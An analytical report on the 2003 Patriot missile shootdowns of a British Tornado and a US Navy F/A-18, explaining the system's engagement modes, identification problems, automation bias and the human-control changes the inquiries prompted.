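# Adding human checks to automated air defence after friendly-fire shootdowns: what changed and whether it works

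## How an automated air defence engagement works and where a person can stop it

Automated air defence systems use radar and computers to detect aircraft and missiles, classify them and guide interceptors towards them. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 militaries operate air defence systems. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot system shot down a British Tornado that its software had classified as a missile, and later a US Navy F/A-18 after the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The Army then gave people a larger role in Patriot's firing decisions. Whether that made another such accident less likely depends on what a person at the controls can see and do, and on how long that person has to act.

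Patriot entered service in January 1984 as an anti-aircraft weapon. Upgrades that began in 1988 added a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. "Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from detecting an object to firing at it, including the people and equipment involved.

### The crew and its commanders

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station in a truck-mounted shelter. During an air battle, the control station is the only part of the battery with people in it, according to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for the early version of the system. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two display consoles, and a third soldier looks after the radios. One console operator starts and follows engagements, while the other is responsible for making sure that the battery does not fire at friendly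 aircraft. The Army had therefore assigned someone in every battery to prevent fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, by 1987 at the latest.

A battalion headquarters directs up to six batteries from a similar shelter, where a tactical director and an assistant work at consoles. The shelter has no radar, so its crew sees the tracks that the batteries send by data link. A track is the system's running record of one object's position, speed, height and course. The headquarters also receives early-warning and intelligence reports, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, an undated manual chapter. The battalion can order a battery to engage, and the order appears as an alert on the battery operator's console. If jamming or an attack cuts the link, the batteries share track data with each other and keep operating without the headquarters.

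An air defence brigade and an Air Force control centre sit above the battalion. The brigade and battalion generally run the air battle over three dedicated circuits: a data link, a voice line on which their two tactical directors handle the identity of tracks, and another voice line on which the directors' assistants handle engagements. The directors can therefore be discussing doubts about a track's identity on one line while their assistants pass an order to shoot at it on the other.

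Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Engagement authority, the right to order fire, can sit at any level of this chain of command, and in 2003 a battery could still fire in self-defence without asking permission. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) says that where friendly aircraft control the sky, Patriot units should expect the air commander to keep tight central control of their fire to prevent fratricide.

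No headquarters can direct every shot in a large air battle, though, so the 1997 doctrine has controllers manage "by exception". They step in to forbid particular engagements and let the rest go ahead without explicit approval.

### From radar return to intercept

People make the first decisions before any target appears. When a battery sets up, soldiers load the computers with the places to defend, the codes for questioning aircraft and the criteria for telling friend from enemy. The U.S. Army wrote in 1987 that these settings would enable the computer to "correctly classify, identify, and engage hostile aircraft", but much of the later trouble came from errors in doing so.

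The radar's flat antenna stays still while electronics steer its beam across an assigned sector. When the beam finds an object, the software opens a track, and once the track is stable, the battery reports it to the battalion. Most tracks correspond to something in the air, but radar interference, for example, can produce a false track, which has no object behind it and may look like any other track on the console.

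The software then classifies the object, which means judging what it is, largely from how it flies. A ballistic missile burns its rocket only early in its flight and then follows an arc. An aircraft or cruise missile runs its engine throughout and may fly low or turn. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions, heads for the battery's own radar. Flight paths do not always fit these types. A fast jet descending towards a Patriot site can for a few seconds follow much the same path as a missile aimed at the site, and software that has to classify early may have only those few seconds of data.

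Identification is a separate judgement about whose object it is. The main tool for it is IFF (identification friend or foe). Equipment at the radar sends out a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically with the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft is also silent if its transponder has failed, is off or holds the wrong code. The equipment that sends the signal can also malfunction. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that warned sailors of this malfunction and, in the same passage, told them that if time was short and no correct reply came, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

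A track's label depends on the IFF result, the track's position and speed, and any electronic emissions from the object. Patriot's labels in 1987 were friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. The crew can assign labels by hand or let the software do it, and this choice is separate from the choice of who fires.

Classification and identification can go wrong independently, but a classification error can also make an identification failure harder to notice. Missiles carry no transponders, so once the software has classified a friendly jet as a missile, the jet's failure to answer an IFF interrogation looks normal. The same silence might have prompted a second look if the jet had been classified as an aircraft.

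Targets that qualify for engagement go into the "to-be-engaged queue", which both consoles display with the most threatening target at the top. Either an operator or the system itself then commits a missile to one of them. The rest of the process is automatic. The computer sends guidance data to a launcher, which counts down and fires, and the radar picks up the missile and steers it towards the target. In the older design, the missile relays what its receiver picks up near the target to the computer on the ground, which corrects the missile's course. The newer PAC-3 interceptor has its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. An operator can abort the missile in flight, but there is little time to do so, and only someone who already doubts the target's identification is likely to try.

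### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, the system ranks the targets and an operator must press a button to engage each one. In automatic mode, it works through the queue, firing at tracks that meet the set criteria unless an operator stops it. If it cannot engage the top target immediately, it may move to the next. The operator can see the same information in both modes, but in automatic mode, hesitating does not prevent a launch. When a battery is in automatic mode and the controllers above it manage by exception, Patriot can fire without anyone having approved the shot.

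Hawley regards the semi-automatic mode as an ordinary step in the development of air defence weapons, slightly more automated than the earlier Hawk system. But an engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against long-range ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person had given the go-ahead, Hawley writes, "The computer fought the air battle." Few friendly aircraft would have been in the way, and the United States would have accepted a great deal of risk in a nuclear war.

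Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace it may share with friendly aircraft, where misclassification and misidentification are much more likely. Yet the logic it inherited from Safeguard left operators few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", where a person can influence an engagement in progress. Automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. Hawley also describes the software as "brittle", meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Studies during Patriot's development, in which Hawley took part, supported the view that automatic mode did not suit conventional air threats, and in its first guidance the Army told units not to use it.

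Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, is more reassuring. Work classes Patriot and the Navy's ship-borne Aegis system as weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under human supervision, and stresses that both can revert quickly to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby. The two accounts are compatible because a crew can leave automatic mode at any time but can adjust little while in it. The protection Work describes therefore depends on somebody noticing in time that the system is in the wrong mode.

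Ballistic missiles changed the Army's practice. Suppose a missile descends at 1.5 kilometres a second and the radar has a firm track on it 60 kilometres away. The crew has at most 40 seconds before impact, and less than that to launch an interceptor in time. A jet flying at 250 metres a second would take four minutes to cover the same distance. These speeds are illustrative, but they show why a procedure that works tolerably against aircraft can fail against missiles. In Hawley's judgement, the details of a ballistic missile engagement are too complex and happen too quickly for people to take a direct part in them.

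In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft that involved the same kinds of classification and identification problems, but none led to a shootdown. The Army left the war confident in automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default and included a warning that the time for decisions against ballistic missiles was "very limited".

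Hawley accepts that there are sound reasons for automation here. Any check that delays mistaken shots also delays correct ones, and when many missiles arrive together, operators who insist on handling each one may be overwhelmed. A crew that trusts the system too little can lose the place it is defending.

### Supervising instead of operating

A person is "in the loop" if they press the button for each target, and "on the loop" if they watch the system act and step in when something looks wrong. The second arrangement is called supervisory control. Under Hawley's definition, the system runs every part of the operation automatically, while the operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes as needed. The operator also relies on a computer display instead of observing the objects directly. A Patriot crew works in a closed shelter, so if the software has labelled a jet as a missile, the crew sees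 a missile symbol.

People are bad at supervising automated systems. Long stretches without incident wear down their attention, and an operator who has been out of the loop takes longer to spot a fault and step back in. Major General Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss in Texas, described the shift in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bode and Watts call the operator's remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex". They were arguing for new treaty law, and trials can measure whether the role is impossible or only very hard. Their conditions for real control are still useful. The operator must know how the system reaches its targeting decisions and what its known weaknesses are, have an adequate understanding of the situation outside, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice before accepting it.

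That scrutiny most often fails because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, even against contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues divide it into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Their example is the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had been watching a film. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system. A Patriot operator commits one by pressing the engage button because the console shows a missile, even though the track's height and speed fit an aircraft better.

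The second example shows why switching to semi-automatic mode may not solve the problem. The button guarantees that a person acts, but not that they have exercised any judgement. Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

### Where a check can go

An operator check is any step at which a person must examine or approve the system's track, classification or engagement before it fires. The kill chain can include several such checks. The table below also includes the settings that crews load beforehand and the abort after launch, since people can intervene at those points too.

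| Point in the sequence | Who can act | Error it could stop | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the settings | Battalion and battery crews | Wrong codes or unsuitable criteria | Nobody yet knows which aircraft will appear |
| Tracking | Battery operators; battalion, by comparing several radars | A false track | A second radar may not cover the same piece of sky |
| Classification | Battery operators; battalion | An aircraft taken for a missile | Seconds to decide; the operator must know how each type flies |
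| Identification | The operator who protects friendly aircraft; battalion; higher air command | A friend labelled unknown or hostile | Needs working IFF and open voice lines |
| Decision to engage | Whoever holds engagement authority; the battery operator in semi-automatic mode | Any earlier error | Delay may let a real missile through |
| Launch | A commander who keeps the launchers on standby | An automatic shot that nobody intended | In automatic mode, making the launchers ready can itself release the shot |
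| Flight | Battery operator | An error that someone notices late | Very little time remains |

People higher in the chain of command are likely to have more outside information, such as flight plans or another unit's radar picture, but checking with them takes longer. A check inside the battery is quicker, but the operator there looks at a display that the software has already filled in. Without another source, the operator can do little more than check whether the track's data fit its label. That check is still useful, because an operator who knows what to look for can spot a speed or height on the console that no ballistic missile would have at that point in its flight.

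## What the inquiries into the 2003 Patriot shootdowns found

Patriot units went to the Iraq war in 2003 to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles but had no assigned role against aircraft. Over about 30 days, up to 40 American batteries and 22 from allied countries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all nine. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same period. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, killing three airmen. Nobody at the consoles had decided to fire at an aircraft; the display showed a missile both times.

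Several bodies investigated the shootdowns, and the public record is much fuller on the Tornado than on the F/A-18. The UK Ministry of Defence released a detailed summary on the Tornado, while US Central Command, which ran the war, released brief findings on both losses. The US Army classified its own board's report, so most of what the public knows of it comes from Hawley, who read the board's documents for the Army Research Laboratory and later quoted from them.

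### The Tornado

A Patriot missile hit Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 shortly before midnight London time on 22 March, early on 23 March in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The jet was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base, and had just begun to descend when it was hit at almost 18,000 feet. The main source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

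The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the console indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They sent an IFF interrogation and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed against such a missile. The board found that the crew had followed the rules, but that the rules were too weak to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft.

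The software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles in service around the world, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. The Ministry of Defence board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that a correct IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The transponder's silence helped the software classify the jet as a missile and then seemed to the Patriot crew to confirm that classification, so the IFF interrogation was not an independent check.

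Ground staff had tested the transponder before the engines started. A British air defence unit at the base, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The board concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off, either by accident or on purpose. Other Patriot crews had meanwhile heard that the dead airmen were at fault, according to *Blue On Blue* (2004) by Riggs, a Texas television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion during the invasion.

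The failed reply was in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF. The battery was also meant to be able to identify the jet by Mode 1, a simple unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Its Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, which the Ministry of Defence board counted as a contributory factor. The missing codes may have mattered less for this jet than for others, because if its transponder had lost power, it probably could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

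The battery was also largely cut off because its communications suite was still on its way from the United States. It reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery that had proper voice and data links, and its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also suspected that the same missing equipment had made it harder for the battery to get the Mode 1 codes.

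The aircraft's route did not protect it either. The Tornado kept to the published speed and height for a return to Ali Al Salem, but the people who wrote the procedure had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. There was a different procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the airmen would have had to know about the failure to use it.

The last check was the Patriot crew's judgement. The Army had trained them, in the Ministry of Defence's words, to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

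This finding supports an operator check more directly than any other from 2003, because it implies that the crew only needed to wait, without identifying the track. However, the board did not state how long a delay would have been enough, and a real anti-radiation missile would have kept approaching the crew's radar while they waited. Sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British board's figure is a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. A minute might allow a radio call to the neighbouring battery, whereas ten seconds would barely allow an operator to read the track's speed and height. The two figures may cover different parts of the same event. The board's figure deserves more weight as a measure of the total time the crew had, since the board had the recorder and the witnesses, while Hawley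 gives his in passing.

Central Command published a much narrower conclusion. The crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" after the aircraft's transponder failed, which led Patriot to misidentify it, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Investigators found no negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them concerning Patriot's software, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures. But on its own, Britain could carry out only remedies involving the aircraft, such as a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a test of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. For Patriot, the board could only send its report to the Americans and recommend that British liaison officers follow up on the American response.

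### Launchers on standby

Commanders in the field made the first change to Patriot within days. They wanted a "second look" before the system engaged anything, Hawley writes, and had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking and ranking targets, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

A battery launches automatically only when it is in automatic mode, a track meets the criteria for engagement, and a launcher is ready to fire. Putting the launcher on standby removed the last condition. When a person made the launcher ready again, the result depended on the battery's mode.

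| Battery's mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing can launch | An operator must still authorise each engagement |
| Automatic | Nothing can launch | The system fires at a qualifying track unless an operator stops it |

Making the launchers ready is therefore only a preparation in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it can be the last step before a launch.

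### The F/A-18

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission. A Patriot battalion had moved up to the Karbala area, south of Baghdad, to protect the Army's advance. Its crews had reason to be nervous because, according to Riggs, intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads.

One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to battalion headquarters, which also classified the flight path as a missile's. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected what it took to be a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the operators in all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile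 missile".

The tactical director at the battalion then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant to prepare for an engagement and either did not know or, under pressure, forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. When the launchers became ready, the system fired. Two interceptors destroyed the F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

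Standby failed as a human check because a commander could not ready the launchers while still withholding fire. The commander could only hold every shot back or release whatever the software had already selected. The director treated readying the launchers as a step towards a later decision, but in the engagement logic it was the only condition still missing for a launch. Anyone who wanted to examine the track had to do so before readying the launchers, just when an approaching missile made readying them most urgent. The person giving the order also sat in a different shelter from the crews whose mode setting determined its effect. The Army later replaced this arrangement with Weapon Safe, a control that requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement.

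Central Command's summary is consistent with Hawley's account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes it as stating that the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that soldiers violated proper procedures for obtaining that status, but the published summary did not specify which procedures. A later description makes the shot sound more deliberate. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 report from CNA, an American research organisation that analyses military operations, in which the operator approved a recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". A separate consent button would have changed little if the operator knowingly approved the shot, but it would at least have made somebody decide if nobody knew that the order would fire the missiles.

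The earlier CNA (2018) report fits Hawley's version better. In that report, the operator ordered the batteries into operating mode and the system engaged automatically a few seconds later. CNA adds that the operator had not examined the track's data before giving the order, and had not been following the available information about aircraft in the area. That information included reports from the crew of an American E-3 early-warning aircraft, who had been tracking both jets and had correctly identified them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking the jets but classified them as unknown, and nobody matched its tracks with the E-3's.

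The accounts disagree about what caused the missile symbol. Hawley attributes it to a false track created by electromagnetic interference with the radar. In his account, the interceptor flew to where the software expected a missile, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be there. According to CNA and Central Command's summary, the jet itself was misclassified. Hawley had given that explanation too, in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), six years before his false-track account. The cause may never be firmly established because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

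Each case would have needed a different check. If the software had misclassified a real jet, the track's speed and height should have looked wrong for a ballistic missile, and an operator who opened the right display could have noticed. A false track might have had a plausible speed and height, so the crew would have needed evidence from outside Patriot to expose it, such as another type of sensor showing no missile there.

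Agreement among Patriot radars was no substitute for an independent check, because the radars were of the same type, ran similar software and may have been affected by the same interference or the same jet. If two radars each wrongly reported a missile one time in a hundred, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong together only one time in ten thousand. Shared causes of error would make this more frequent, so the second report may have increased confidence without adding much evidence.

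### False alarms that did not end in a launch

The battalion had been seeing false missile tracks for weeks. Before the invasion, Riggs was in its operations centre in Kuwait when the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile appeared. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's on-site trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice, and the soldiers struggled to tell them from real ones. According to a later internal Army briefing, a battery in Jordan had met the same problem before the war, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait.

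Crews sometimes kept the system's mistakes from leading to a launch. About 100 miles south of the battery that shot down White's jet, another battery's display changed the other F/A-18 from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. That battery also had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data more closely and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its display at once and lost contact with headquarters. It was authorized to fire in that situation, but its officers no longer trusted the display and held their fire.

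Riggs had left the battery before 2 April, so his accounts of these two later episodes rely on Army sources he does not name. They are still the closest the 2003 record comes to a comparison. The southern battery faced the same kind of error with the same equipment, but it was farther from the apparent target, so it had more time. The next day's crew had little more information than before, but it had just learned that the display could be wrong.

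### The F-16 and the Patriot battery

In the third incident, two days after the Tornado loss, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery, believing that its radar had targeted the aircraft, according to NBC News. The missile damaged the radar and hurt nobody. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that it had mistakenly identified the F-16 as an enemy. The Defense Science Board attributes the shot to the pilot's belief that the battery was an enemy missile system.

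A person in full control of the weapon fired this mistaken shot. Such mistakes were common in 2003. CNA counts 19 of 109 American casualties in the major combat phase as friendly fire, often because someone misidentified friendly forces. In one of its examples, attack pilots saw orange on a convoy of British vehicles near Basra, wondered whether it might be a recognition panel and asked their controller. The controller, who had the wrong information, told them that no friendly forces were near, and they attacked.

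### Identification, isolation and trust

Much of the American material lists IFF problems first. Central Command blamed the Tornado loss on the transponder, and the Defense Science Board began its list of shortfalls with Mode 4, which had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board said it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support to be fixed properly. According to an early Army lessons-learned briefing described by Government Executive, exercises in the region had already shown that crews could positively identify too few aircraft, partly because the number of interrogations overloaded the transponders. The briefing recommended non-electronic methods, such as predesignated safe areas for friendly aircraft.

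By the British board's reasoning, better IFF would have saved the Tornado. Poor IFF explains the loss of the F/A-18 less well, because the E-3's crew had correctly identified the aircraft and the failure was in getting that information to the people with the missiles. The Defense Science Board treated this as a problem of the whole air defence network. It judged that Patriot, the E-3 and the Navy's Aegis ships were a long way from routinely sharing and matching their tracks, although military planners tend to assume they do, and that a battery in the field could be "very much alone".

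Isolation also explains the Tornado loss better than the F/A-18 loss. The battery that fired at the Tornado lacked proper links to anyone else. The units involved in the F/A-18 loss did have links, but these passed a mistaken missile report from one shelter to the next, and the correct identification was not matched to it. More links help only if they bring in independent information and someone uses it.

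Trust in the software came up in both accidents and in nearly every inquiry. The British board listed training to trust the system as a contributory factor. According to Hawley, the US Army's board criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and training that taught drills at the expense of judgement. It considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. The Defense Science Board noted that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

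The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require an automated design, but argued that the design was a poor match for a war with nine missile engagements and 41,000 friendly sorties. It recommended "more operator involvement and control", with changes to software, displays and training to make that possible. It expected later wars to be harder, with missiles and enemy aircraft arriving together. A heavier attack would make a mistaken shot more likely and leave operators less time to prevent one, a problem the board's public summary does not resolve. The board did not estimate how many of the nine missiles a slower procedure might have let through.

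The Army Research Laboratory looked further back for causes. Major General Vane, whose email about boredom and panic had prompted its review, already had the details of both incidents. He wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where they were almost inevitable. Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. They described a failure in two stages. In the first, which they called "undisciplined automation", designers automated functions without working out what would be left for people to do, or whether people could do it. In the second, "automation misuse", crews relied on the automation more than it deserved. The laboratory put most of the responsibility on the first stage, and on the commanders and trainers who had encouraged the second.

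Operational tests before the war had already shown that Patriot's software misclassified tracks. Developers had not fully corrected the fault, and information about it had not reached the training courses or operating procedures. Hawley writes that everyone assumed operators would compensate and nobody tested whether they could. On this account, a human check already existed in 2003, at least on paper, and the Army relied on it without measuring how well it worked.

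Hawley, the laboratory's lead author, was not a neutral investigator, because he came to the accidents with a theory they appeared to confirm. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned that automatic operation would lead the Army into trouble, and he recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. A warning written eleven years before the accidents is better evidence than an explanation constructed afterwards, but it also gave Hawley a stake in the finding. The British board and the Defense Science Board had no such stake and reached similar conclusions about trust, which makes the laboratory's finding more credible.

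The inquiries agree that crews trusted the software too readily and had too little other information, but they differ over how much the transponder mattered. The two accidents also suggest different remedies. According to the British account, the crew decided to fire on the Tornado, so a rule requiring human consent would not by itself have prevented the shootdown. The crew would also have needed a reason to hesitate. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley says the director never decided to fire, so an explicit consent step could have helped even without better crew training.

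### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley puts the share of engagements that were fratricides at 18% and calls it unacceptable. The figure is accurate and alarming, but it doesn't measure the chance that Patriot will make a mistake.

The share of Patriot engagements that were mistakes depends heavily on how many real missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired ninety missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2%, but the system and its crews would have been no safer. The two losses in 41,000 friendly sorties amount to about one in 20,500. The Defense Science Board reasoned similarly that, with some 60 batteries watching that many flights, Patriot radars may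 have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could produce an accident.

Both figures describe the same war. At one error per 20,500 friendly sorties, 41,000 sorties produce two false targets. If only nine real missiles arrive, those two make up almost a fifth of the system's targets. A crew has more reason to doubt a missile symbol when there are many friendly flights and few missiles than when it is under mass attack, even if the software is equally accurate in both cases.

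Two events are also too few to give a precise rate. If every engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%. Two more accidents could easily happen in a later war even if a remedy had halved the true rate, and there could easily be none even if the remedy had no effect.

The 18% also does not measure how often crews accepted the software's errors. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the campaign, and Patriot fired on hardly any of them. Some may have vanished before anyone could act or failed to meet the criteria for engagement. In other cases, people saw the mistake and did not fire. Calculating the catch rate, the share of wrong classifications that operators stop, would have required a record of all these cases, but the battalion's recorders were broken.

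### What an accident inquiry can establish

The inquiries are strongest in explaining how the shootdowns happened. Investigators could inspect the Tornado's wreckage, test how its transponder might have failed and establish which codes the battery had loaded. They could trace the F/A-18 engagement to an order whose effect depended on a mode setting. These findings identify real weaknesses, and repairing a fault such as a cockpit warning that does not light up is justified without evidence from many accidents.

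Deciding which weakness mattered most is harder. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reanalysed the Tornado loss. McCarthy objects to inquiries that treat an accident as a chain of failures, because they tend to stop once they reach an operator who departed from a procedure. The thesis looks for missing or ineffective controls at each level of command, and asks why each person's actions made sense at the time. It found that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, so one failure in the aircraft was enough to defeat it. McCarthy also warns against calculating risk as though failures were independent. For example, the missing communications suite deprived the crew of the wider air picture and may also have deprived them of the Mode 1 codes.

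The US Army's board recommended that the tactical director receive a formal reprimand from a general for failing to stop the F/A-18 engagement. According to Hawley, the board reasoned that there was enough evidence to abort after the missiles had launched. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as foreseeable once one knows about it. The timing supports him. According to NBC News, Navy officials told White's father that the pilot saw the two launches and tried to evade the missiles, which reached him in less than ten seconds. In that time the director would have had to realise that the order had fired the missiles, doubt a track that two batteries and the headquarters had all reported, and get an abort instruction to the right crew. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post.

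The board's reasoning affects the choice of remedy as well as who is blamed. If the evidence was clear enough at the time, the Army could conclude that it needed a more alert director. But if the evidence became clear only afterwards, reprimanding this director, however strongly, will probably not stop the next one from doing the same thing.

No accident inquiry can show how much a remedy lowers the rate of accidents, because investigators study the engagements that went wrong and have no comparable record of those in which the same check succeeded or delayed a shot at a real missile. The British board's finding about delay applies to one jet on one flight path, and does not show how often waiting would correct a classification or how often a battery that waited would lose its radar. Standby shows the danger of adopting a remedy on the strength of a diagnosis alone. Commanders correctly concluded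 from the Tornado loss that somebody should look again before Patriot fired, but standby, their way of arranging this, was part of the sequence of events that killed White less than two weeks later.

After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval. Hawley notes that the system did not launch again during the war. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came within Patriot's range either, so the rest of the campaign could not show whether the approval requirement worked.

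## How engagement procedures and controls were changed

The Air Force's approval rule was the quickest change after the loss of the F/A-18. The Army later added a control that stops automatic launches and more supervision in the kill chain. It also introduced software and IFF equipment intended to reduce the number of false or unidentified tracks that crews have to judge. Only the approval rule has a fairly firm date. For the other changes, public sources give little more than a year by which each existed.

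| Change | Date | Step it alters | Failure it answers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force approval for every shot, even in self-defence | After 2 April 2003; still in force in January 2017 | Decision to engage | An isolated crew fired at the Tornado in self-defence | Often too slow against ballistic missiles; needs working communications |
| Weapon Safe | Between October 2004 and February 2011 | Launch | Readying the launchers released the shot at the F/A-18 | An operator must consent to each engagement |
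| More oversight of engagement decisions | In place by January 2017 | Tracking to decision to engage | Three command posts confirmed each other's mistake | More messages and more work in the same few seconds |
| Software against false tracks | In the version tested in 2017 | Tracking | Missile symbols with no missile behind them | A stricter filter may delay or reject a real missile |
| IFF Mode 5 | In Patriot by 2017 | Identification | Unreliable replies in Mode 4 | Aircraft and batteries all need working equipment and current codes |

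### Who may order a shot

The Air Force's approval rule removed even a battery's right to fire in self-defence, which the crew that shot down the Tornado had used. Hawley reported in January 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. Bode and Watts wrote in 2021 that the requirement continued, but their source is Hawley, so their statement is not separate evidence about the years between 2017 and 2021.

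The new rule would probably have saved the Tornado, even if nobody at a higher headquarters had identified the jet. It requires a crew that cannot reach the Air Force to hold its fire, and by the British board's reasoning a delay would probably have been enough.

The approval rule fits the F/A-18 loss less well. An Air Force controller might have known from the E-3's crew that two friendly jets were in the area. But the rule restrains deliberate decisions to fire, and in Hawley's account the battalion's tactical director did not mean to order a shot. The rule only works if something else keeps the equipment from firing before approval is given.

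The main drawback of requiring approval for each shot is delay. Suppose a request passes from the battery to the battalion, then to the brigade and the Air Force control centre, and each step takes five seconds. If the controller takes ten seconds to decide and the answer returns at the same speed, the whole process takes 40 seconds, as long as the ballistic missile in the earlier example takes to arrive. Hawley considers approval for each shot impractical against many ballistic missiles, and writes that the decision in essence "took Patriot out of the fight".

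Commanders could avoid much of the delay by approving shots at missiles in advance and keeping case-by-case approval for aircraft. This would allow for the higher speed of missiles, but crews would have to rely on the software's classification to know which rule applied. The display showed a missile before both mistaken shots in 2003, so the advance approval would have covered them.

The approval rule also makes a battery more dependent on its communication links. If it loses contact, it cannot defend even its own radar, which gives an enemy another reason to jam those links.

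American doctrine differs on which level of command should hold this authority. CNA (2018) notes that some Army publications favour control by the lowest tactical unit, while Air Force doctrine favours central control, often by a very senior commander. Based on experience, CNA supported a middle course in which a brigade or battalion exercises control and higher headquarters supports it with resources and authority. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study of autonomous weapons, also warns against keeping release authority at unnecessarily high levels.

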